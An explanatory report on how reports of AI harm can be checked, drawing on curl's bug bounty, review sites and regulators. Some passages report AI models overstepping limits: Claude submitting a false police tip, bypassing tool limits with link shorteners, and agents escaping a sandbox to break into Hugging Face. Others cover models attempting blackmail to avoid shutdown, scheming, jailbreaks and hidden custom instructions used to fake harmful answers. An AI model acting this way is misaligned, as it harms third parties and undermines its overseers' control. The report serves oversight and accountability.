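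Few of the new findings were nearly as serious as Tong's. Stenberg complained in the autumn that AI models kept finding odd combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use. Each time a vulnerability is published, security teams around the world have to spend time checking and updating their copies of curl. Over the last few years, the curl team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions in the lower two of its four severity levels.

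AI tools could also be overconfident. Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's code in May and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent hours on the list and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

The volume of reports led curl to try two unusual measures. In July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports, except where it had obligations to paying customers. The maintainers came back rested and no emergency had emerged, though Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers more time to exploit a vulnerability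 before users get the fix, and Stenberg saw no way to avoid that.

### What each defence does to honest newcomers

Bugcrowd competes with HackerOne, and its clients include OpenAI. In March 2026, its queue of unsorted reports grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely because of poor submissions. The table lists its defences along with those that curl and HackerOne have used or considered.

| Defence | Known effect | Honest people it can shut out |
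|---|---|---|
| Ban the sender (curl, Bugcrowd) | Weak alone, because a banned sender can open a new account | People who believed a chatbot and meant well |
| Lower the sender's reputation (HackerOne) | A mild threat to regulars and almost none to new accounts | Newcomers, if a good reputation becomes a condition for reporting |
| Suspend for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row (Bugcrowd) | Not known | Beginners who keep making mistakes |
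| Check identity (Bugcrowd) | Not measured, but makes bans harder to evade | People who need to stay anonymous |
| Limit reports from newcomers (Bugcrowd) | Not measured | A newcomer who finds several real faults |
| Take a deposit (suggested to curl) | Untested at curl | People who can't pay |
| Stop paying (curl) | Slop faded within months, partly for other reasons | Researchers who need the income |

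A reputation threshold would be a particular problem for curl, because most of its reports come from people who have never reported to the project before. Bugcrowd takes a milder approach, handling reports from researchers with good records faster and making new accounts wait.

The suspension rule could also catch honest people. Someone whose reports are right 15% of the time, which is curl's average, has about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of getting the first ten wrong. Bugcrowd's policy, as announced in March, therefore calls for a review after ten wrong reports, and for suspension only if the sender used automation or AI without properly checking the results. But a spammer could send nine bad reports from one account and then open another. Bugcrowd later closed this gap for the bounties it manages by requiring proof of identity before anyone can submit a report.

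Rejecting every report written with AI would be a mistake. Bugcrowd argues that AI detectors produce too many false positives and that some of the best research now uses AI. A ban like Tripadvisor's on AI-written reviews would have excluded almost every good report curl received in 2026.

Some platforms now also use AI to sort the reports. HackenProof lets software triage 70% of submissions with no human involved, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). This saves a lot of work, but if the software wrongly rejects a report, the mistake may go unnoticed.

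### Why a deposit works differently for reports of harm

Readers of Stenberg's blog have repeatedly suggested charging people to submit a report and returning the money if the report is good. Ignoring the sender's time, a report is then worth sending as long as

pR > (1 − p)D,

where p is the chance that the report is valid, R the reward and D the deposit. curl's average reward was about $1,150. At that price, someone whose reports are right only 1% of the time would still profit with a deposit of $11, but not with one of $12. The $1 that one reader proposed would have changed little.

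Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are a burden, and because some people with real findings wouldn't pay. One reader who uses curl at work commented that neither he nor his employer could pay. Stopping the rewards sets R to zero, which removes the profit without charging anybody.

A site for reports of AI harm could seldom discourage fake reports by ending payments, because it would probably pay nothing in the first place. People who invent reports to hurt a competitor get their reward elsewhere, as do the credit repair firms that flood the CFPB with complaints. Requiring a deposit with each report would also deter the wrong people. Someone harmed by a chatbot has nothing to gain from the site and could lose the deposit if nobody can confirm the story, while a company attacking a rival could treat it as a small business expense.

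### Running the code

The curl team can test the reports it receives. Stenberg asks senders for a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that triggers the fault when the team runs it. Tong's report in September included a reproducer, and the team confirmed the vulnerability within hours.

A working reproducer makes most of the four checks unnecessary. Many people who report to curl use pseudonyms, and Stenberg says their age, experience and employer don't matter. They don't need to show that they have used curl for anything or that anyone has suffered harm, because the team only has to find out whether the fault exists. A false report can waste an afternoon, but somebody can expose it by testing it or reading the code closely enough.

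Bugcrowd wants the people who send reports to do more of the work of proving them. It argues that a person should review a report only if it includes a working demonstration or software can validate it automatically. Among the defences against slop, this one probably does the least harm to skilled newcomers, who can prove their point without any reputation. But it would exclude a user who notices something alarming and can't write a program to show it.

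A successful test also doesn't settle whether a fault matters. In late 2025 someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The curl team agreed that the code did this and fixed the bug, but refused to list it as a vulnerability because the internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times and decided in its favour on 24 June.

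AI developers can use the same approach for some flaws, such as a prompt that reliably makes a model reveal private data, but it is much less useful for many reports of harm. Suppose a man says that a chatbot encouraged him to stop taking his medication and that he then fell ill. The model may answer differently the next time, and even an identical answer wouldn't show that he had followed the advice or that stopping the medication made him ill. Stenberg needed less than a day to establish that the buffer overflow reported in December 2023 didn't exist, but an investigator could spend weeks on the man's report and still not know whether it was true.

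## Developers reporting on themselves and on one another

Developers have the transcripts, so they can sometimes answer in minutes a question that an outside investigator can't answer at all. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, shared information about flaws with other companies and published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour. They did most of this voluntarily and largely decided for themselves how much to make public.

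### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, but not the more powerful o3-pro, VentureBeat reports.

OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, the connection that outside programmers use to build a model into their own products. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). The testers could therefore see behaviour that an ordinary customer might not, but only in models that were already on sale. An API doesn't show other people's conversations, so neither company could learn how often the other's users came to harm.

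The table combines OpenAI's results with those in a summary of Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's rules when a user objects | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks, tricks for getting around safeguards | OpenAI | Claude models generally behind o3 and o4-mini |
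| Making up facts | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made up more |
| Scheming against the user or operator | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least |
| Helping with drug synthesis, bioweapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Endorsing a user's delusions | Anthropic | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
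| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model tried it in some staged scenarios |

A developer that tests a competitor's models has an obvious reason to be unfair, as a hotel would if it reviewed its neighbour. The easiest results to believe are therefore the ones that favoured the competitor. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, and in OpenAI's tests, Claude was better at sticking to an operator's rules. Both companies also had a reason to be polite, because each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its rival's models.

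The comparisons were also rough. In one test, OpenAI took conversations in which its testers had found weaknesses in particular models and replayed the messages to the others, which could easily miss a weakness peculiar to Claude. In a jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for the grading software's mistakes. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and its set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Both companies used artificial situations designed to be difficult, so a site that converted the results into a safety score would mislead its readers.

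Each company chose its own tests and published its own findings. The companies released their findings simultaneously, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No outside body decided which results to publish, so readers had to trust the companies not to withhold the worst ones. Arena similarly let developers withhold the scores of private test versions.

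*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use that both companies called unrelated to them. Anthropic tested competitors' models again in 2026, this time on its own, looking for behaviour such as altering records or hiding a change to code. The two companies do not appear to have tested each other's models a second time. A site that pools reports couldn't rely on rivals to evaluate each other regularly if either one could end the arrangement by closing the other's account.

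### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as the methods of someone trying to break into a model; and dangerous capabilities, for instance in biological weapons or hacking.

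This goes further than the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, whose members share information about forgers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so an early warning could prevent harm. But the Forum's examples mostly concern attackers and catastrophes. The definition of a flaw includes weaknesses in a model's intended functioning, so it might cover a chatbot that flatters a patient into stopping medication, but the Forum doesn't describe cases of that kind.

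Very little of the shared information becomes public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have benefited from exchanging security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but it describes these only in general terms. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members would enforce it.

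Some of this secrecy is justified. A public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers before anyone had fixed the flaws, and companies may tell competitors things they would never publish. But the Forum could publish how many flaws its members had shared, and how many they had fixed, without revealing how any of the flaws worked. Even those counts would let readers see whether the arrangement was achieving much.

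Members can also brief governments. In a paper on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and often informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. It wants clearer legal protections for companies that share information. With those protections, companies would probably share more, though they could still keep embarrassing failures to themselves.

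### Claude's false murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had assigned it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

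The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it, and they then found it in the site's records. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they complained that the company had taken months to inform them.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests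 after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company then cut web access in all its internal tests.

The Philadelphia case is a strong argument for self-reporting. No user was involved, nobody was hurt, and the police had just one more piece of spam. Only Anthropic's records could connect it to Claude. Users' complaints, news stories and outside tests would probably never have revealed it.

The police could confirm the story because they had their own copy of the tip. Readers can't check most of the other cases. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told each agency and briefed the White House, so some outsiders know the details. But Anthropic itself judged the impact "minimal", and an affected agency might have disagreed.

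Even an honest developer can overlook incidents. In July, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noticed that the search had missed a set of them. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

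The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a method that catches 70% of incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and the searchers already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could test the method better by having outsiders hide realistic fake incidents among the transcripts without telling the searchers.

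In another case, outsiders found the problem first. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Its August report was therefore partly about its own conduct, and a pooled system should include evaluators' mistakes too.

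The institute could publish before Anthropic had finished its analysis. But it tested a version of the model without the usual safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary customer could not have obtained. Even a government evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to run such a test.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

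OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the decision to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

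The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

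Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that she had received this access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about whether OpenAI's Astra models could still be monitored.

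Much of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Dated copies of the policies and Korbak's messages to METR might settle this question, but neither side's public statements include them. Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have broken a rule about confidential information, and some managers may also have wanted METR to learn less.

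The dismissals came after METR's report, so they can't have influenced it, but they could hamper the next investigation. An evaluator needs people inside the company to explain how to interpret the logs and which ones are missing. If those people think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, even if OpenAI dismissed the three for entirely proper reasons. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

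It also asks the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This would be a big improvement on public API access, since evaluators could look for failures the company hadn't thought to mention. But they may also have to follow employees' confidentiality rules, and the company could withdraw their access. To be independent, an evaluator would need a contract that protected its access for a fixed period and let it publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

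### Who may call a review site independent

Developers could avoid depending on each other's goodwill by setting up the pooled site themselves. American law allows this but limits how they could describe the site. Since 21 October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials has forbidden a business to misrepresent a website or organisation that it owns, controls or operates as a source of independent reviews of products that include its own.

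In 2017 the FTC settled a case against two brothers who sold trampolines online and promoted them through supposedly independent bodies, including one called Trampoline Safety of America. OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same problem if they owned a site that rated their chatbots alongside those of smaller competitors and called the ratings independent.

This part of the rule doesn't cover consumer reviews, so it would apply to the site's own safety ratings but not to reports from users. It also doesn't define a site as company-controlled for taking a developer's money. A site with its own board could accept funding from developers and still describe itself as independent, though readers would want to know who paid for it and whether a funder could remove the director.

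The rule also bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. Businesses may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A court can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. A company that paid for invented accounts of harm by a competitor's chatbot would probably break the rule once a review site published them. The rule would be less useful against fake reports sent privately to a developer or security agency, because it defines a consumer review as one that has been published. It also targets businesses rather than individual pranksters, and it doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting other people's fakes.

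The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives honest users some protection. A company can't use standard terms of service to forbid customers to review its products or conduct, or to charge them a penalty for doing so. The law also covers performance assessments, so a chatbot user who publishes a careful account of a failure should be protected.

The protection doesn't extend to trade secrets or to content that is clearly false, and defamation law still applies. It doesn't oblige a company to let anyone test its model or to keep anyone's account open. It covers only individuals who had to accept a standard contract without negotiating, so an organisation such as METR, which negotiates its access, has to secure the right to publish in its agreement.

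### When cooperation looks like collusion

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on things like prices or output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

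The suit is about slowing development, not about sharing reports of harm. A public site listing past failures would be much easier to defend, because customers would benefit and each company could decide separately how to respond. American competition authorities took a similar view in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

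The risk would grow if developers used the site to reach joint decisions. Suppose several models share a dangerous flaw, and their developers agree not to release new versions until every developer has fixed it. This might improve safety, but customers could call it an agreement to restrict supply. Developers who jointly refused to do business with a low-rated competitor would also risk a lawsuit. An independent operator could reduce these risks by collecting each company's reports separately and keeping unreleased products, launch dates and prices out of the exchange.

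Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating, because their lawyers will ask whether sharing a flaw is worth the trouble. A legal duty to report incidents would partly solve this, since a company that sends a required report to a regulator isn't making an agreement with its competitors.

### What developers have to report

Two laws now require the developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required these reports since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to report.

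| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
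| Can the public report? | Yes, but only the same kinds of incident | People can complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

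California's Office of Emergency Services has to accept reports of critical safety incidents from anyone, but the law is mainly about catastrophes and models that escape control. A man who fell ill after a chatbot told him to stop taking his medication would probably not qualify. His case better fits the EU definition, which includes serious harm to one person's health. The developer would still need to learn of the case and accept that its model had played a part before reporting it.

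The false murder tip probably falls outside both laws, since it injured nobody and disrupted nothing important. Anthropic disclosed more than either law required, and a system that relied only on legally required reports would have missed the case.

The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. It has postponed most of them to December 2027 and August 2028, so reports of serious incidents under these rules will add little to a pooled system before then.

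Whether a legal duty changes a company's behaviour depends on the fine and on the chance of discovery. Suppose publicity about an incident would cost a developer D, the fine for hiding it is P, and q is the chance that it comes out anyway. Looking only at money, the developer does better to report if

q > D / (D + P).

If D is $10 million and P is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, concealment pays unless the chance of discovery is above 91%. For a developer with the same D and a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, so reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above about 3%. Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, as Meriton's A$3 million penalty showed, so the real threshold would usually be higher. Outside evaluators can raise the chance of discovery even when the fine is small.

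Employees can report too. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who took the same warning to METR would need some other protection, such as a company policy that clearly allowed it.

The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies and pressure on them. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force told AI companies the following month to report any rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. The task force acted because an Anthropic test model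 had submitted visa applications.

The task force warned that it wouldn't tolerate delayed notification, but its first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. It has until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system could give officials a fuller picture than any outsider has now, but people choosing a chatbot would learn from it only if the government published some of the reports.

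## Which reports of AI harm can be checked, and which cannot

The table compares how far each system gets with the four checks.

| System | Real, distinct person | Used the product | Event happened | Product caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia and Booking.com | Mostly, from the payment | Yes, from the booking, though the guest may not have arrived | No | No |
| Tripadvisor and Trustpilot | Partly, from posting habits | No, apart from weak "verified" labels | No | No |
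| VAERS (vaccines) | No | No | Not on arrival | Only for groups of patients, using other data |
| CFPB (finance) | Partly, by email and phone since 2026 | Yes, by the company | Only by the company | Only by the company |
| NHTSA (cars) | Yes, if it investigates | Yes, if it investigates | Usually, if it investigates | Often, from the car's data |
| LMArena | Partly, from logins | Yes | Yes, it has both answers | Doesn't apply |
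| AI Incident Database | Through the published source | Through the published source | Through the published source | Editors judge from documents |
| FLARE-AI | No | Only with a session identifier | Left to the recipients | Left to the recipients |
| curl | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Yes, by running the code | Unnecessary |
| Developers' own searches | Unnecessary | Yes, from logs | Yes, for what the model did | Sometimes |

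NHTSA, curl and the developers can check individual reports most thoroughly, because they can consult a machine's record or run the product again. A chatbot's record is the transcript, so investigators need to know whether the transcript is genuine and whether the model would behave that way again.

### Why an account proves less than a booking

Chatbot accounts can be free, so a forger can use the product from as many accounts as the developer fails to block. A forger can also tell a chatbot to recommend something dangerous and then report the recommendation, whereas a hotel guest can't make the lift break down by asking it to. Such a report is misleading even though the account is real and the conversation happened.

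Even honest reports can be hard to check, because two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and users' settings may differ. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which apply to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these can be up to 1,500 characters long on free accounts and 5,000 on most paid ones. Instructions for a project override them, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also lets users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and has protections for accounts it classes as belonging to teenagers.

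If one hotel guest complains about a broken lift, another who stayed that night can confirm or deny it. But ChatGPT can answer the same question differently for different users, so a second user who gets a sensible answer hasn't shown that the first one lied.

### Logs and shared links

A screenshot proves little, because anyone can change a web page's text in their own browser before taking the picture. The developer's log is much better evidence. If a session identifier leads to a logged conversation that matches the user's copy, the exchange took place. The log may also contain the model version, the user's settings and their earlier messages.

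But users then depend on the developer's honesty, as Tesla owners depended on the manufacturer's. Digital signatures could make them less dependent. If the developer signed each answer with a secret key before sending it, anyone could later use a public key to confirm that nobody had altered the text. The developer couldn't convincingly deny an answer it had signed. The signature would also have to cover the user's messages and instructions, or a forger could hide having asked for the bad advice.

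ChatGPT users already have a simpler option, which is to share a link to a copy of the conversation on OpenAI's website. A shared link is much stronger evidence than a screenshot because the user can't edit ChatGPT's words in it. But OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can be limited to a single answer, without the rest of the conversation. The link also doesn't show the user's custom instructions.

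A forger could write a custom instruction that says, "If I ask about my tablets, tell me to throw them away," then ask an innocent question about their tablets and share the result. If ChatGPT follows the instruction, the shared text is genuine, but readers can't see the instruction that caused the bad answer. An investigator could ask for the user's data export, which includes custom instructions, but the user could edit that file before sending it.

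The link stops working if the user deletes the conversation or the account, and the owner of a personal account can update the copy to include later messages. An investigator should therefore save the conversation as soon as the report arrives. One way is to continue it in ChatGPT, which creates a copy in the investigator's account that the user can't delete.

Only members of a business, education or healthcare workspace can open links from it. An employee who wants to report a failure at work may therefore have no link that an outsider can open.

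### Proving what a website sent

Cryptography can show what a website sent even if the website doesn't cooperate, but a normal secure connection isn't enough. It lets the user's browser verify that a page came from ChatGPT, but it doesn't let the user prove this to anyone else. The browser and the server protect their messages with the same secret keys, so the user could have forged the server's side of the exchange.

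*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains a way around this problem. The user's computer sets up the connection jointly with a second computer, called a notary, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the readable text. At the end it signs a coded summary of the session, and the user can reveal all or part of the text to an investigator. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), the investigator checks that text against the notary's signature and the website's public key.

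A valid proof shows that a particular server sent particular text during a particular session. Someone who hadn't planned ahead could reopen an old conversation and prove what the server sent when they reopened it, as long as neither they nor the developer had deleted the conversation.

The notary still has to be honest, because a dishonest one could help a forger fake a session. A reporting site could act as the notary itself, which would satisfy its own investigators but perhaps not the developer. Revealing only part of a session protects the user's privacy, but it also lets a forger hide the instructions that produced a bad answer. The site could therefore require proof of the whole conversation and of the settings page. Few people would do this by hand after a frightening experience, so the site would need to provide a tool that does it in a couple of clicks.

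### Running the question again

An investigator who can't authenticate the transcript can still ask the model the same question. If the model gives the bad answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the investigator needs at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For rare behaviour, that is about 3 divided by p.

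| How often the bad answer occurs | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Failing to reproduce a reported answer once, or even 100 times, is only weak evidence that the user's report is false. An investigator who tries 3,000 times has only a 26% chance of seeing an answer that the AI gives once in 10,000 times. If a million people ask similar questions, about 100 of them will get that answer.

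If an investigator can reproduce the bad answer, that confirms a flaw in the model, but not that the user who filed the report ever saw that answer. For many purposes the flaw matters more than the user's account, because the developer can fix it regardless of who found it.

The attempts also have to resemble the original conversation. A model may give bad advice only after 50 earlier messages, and if the investigator retypes those messages, the model's replies will differ from the originals. If the investigator has access that lets them supply the whole transcript, including the original replies, they can have the model redo just the last answer. This works well for a conversation of a few pages, but it is much harder for one that lasted months or drew on what the chatbot remembered from other chats.

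### Testing whether the model has changed

The investigator may also be talking to a different model. Statistical tests can compare a large sample of answers from a developer's API with a sample from a model that the tester trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a measure that works roughly like this:

difference = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between the groups.

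One version counts the positions where two answers have the same character or piece of a word. If both groups of answers came from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the groups as within them. To see how large a difference chance could produce, researchers shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the difference each time.

Such tests can miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this test on a smaller model that had been replaced with a compressed version of itself. The test had less than a 20% chance of detecting the swap, and usually about 5%. It can also give false alarms, because different software can make the same model's answers quite different, even at a reputable provider.

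*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another way to check whether an API is running the same model as the tester's own copy. For each question, the tester gets one answer from the API and many, typically 100, from their copy. They use the model's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread out evenly over many questions. The test requires a copy of the model that the tester can fully inspect, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

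These tests can't attribute a single answer to a model, because an unusual answer may just be one the model rarely gives. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a model produces nearly the same output each time if it runs with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices. A developer that stored the seed with each conversation could check a disputed answer by generating it again, as long as it still had the model.

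A site that pools harm reports could ask every major chatbot the same few hundred questions each week and keep the answers. These tests would be most useful for detecting changes over time. If a model's answers had changed between the report and the investigation, a failure to reproduce the problem would be weak evidence that the report was false.

### Who has the evidence, and for how long

Besides the developer's log, an investigator may need the user's account of what they did next and, if they fell ill, their medical records. The user may be reluctant to share any of this.

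OpenAI sensibly advises people not to put health information, financial details or other sensitive personal information in shared content, but anyone who reports bad medical advice by linking to the conversation has to ignore that guidance. The transcript may also describe relatives or colleagues who never agreed to appear in a database. Investigators should receive transcripts privately, and the public entry should contain only a summary.

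Deleting data protects users but can destroy their evidence. When someone deletes their ChatGPT account, OpenAI deletes the custom instructions linked to it within 30 days. If the user hadn't opted out of having their chats used to improve its services, OpenAI may keep chat records with the user's identity removed. The company could use those records to study how often a failure occurs, but not to confirm one person's report. A reporting form could avoid this by letting the user ask the developer to preserve one conversation for, say, a year.

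Developers also retire products. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* sets 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files. Their creators can move the instructions to a different kind of product, but it may not behave the same way. Once a developer retires a model completely, nobody else can run it unless its files are public. Developers could keep retired models available to approved investigators for a few years.

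### A fake answer from Google

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, putting AI-written summaries above its search results. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd and dangerous answers. Some were real, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. But Google's post *AI Overviews* said that a very large number were fake, and that the dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant, leaving dogs in cars, and depression "never appeared".

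Quartz described a "viral case" in which an answer had supposedly encouraged a depressed user to kill themselves. The same article quoted Google's statement about fake screenshots. Google didn't identify individual screenshots, but this was probably one of those it meant. Readers of the article couldn't tell whether the answer had ever existed.

Google suggested that people who saw a suspicious screenshot do the search themselves. This would expose a fake if Google always gave the same answer, but the company made more than a dozen technical changes in response to the real failures. After those changes, repeating the search would not reproduce the answer in a screenshot, even if the screenshot was real.

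Google said it had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. Even at that rate, an outsider would have to try about 21 million random queries for a 95% chance of finding a violation. Searching for the exact wording in the screenshot is far more likely to reproduce the result, so a reporting site should ask for that wording and run the search within minutes.

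Only a notary's proof from the original user or Google's own records could settle whether the answer had appeared. Google had an obvious interest in calling the worst screenshots fake, though it admitted that other embarrassing ones were real.

### A death after months of conversation

Little is uncertain about the first three checks in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents blame ChatGPT. In their lawsuit, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* says he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It says his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and argues that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family.

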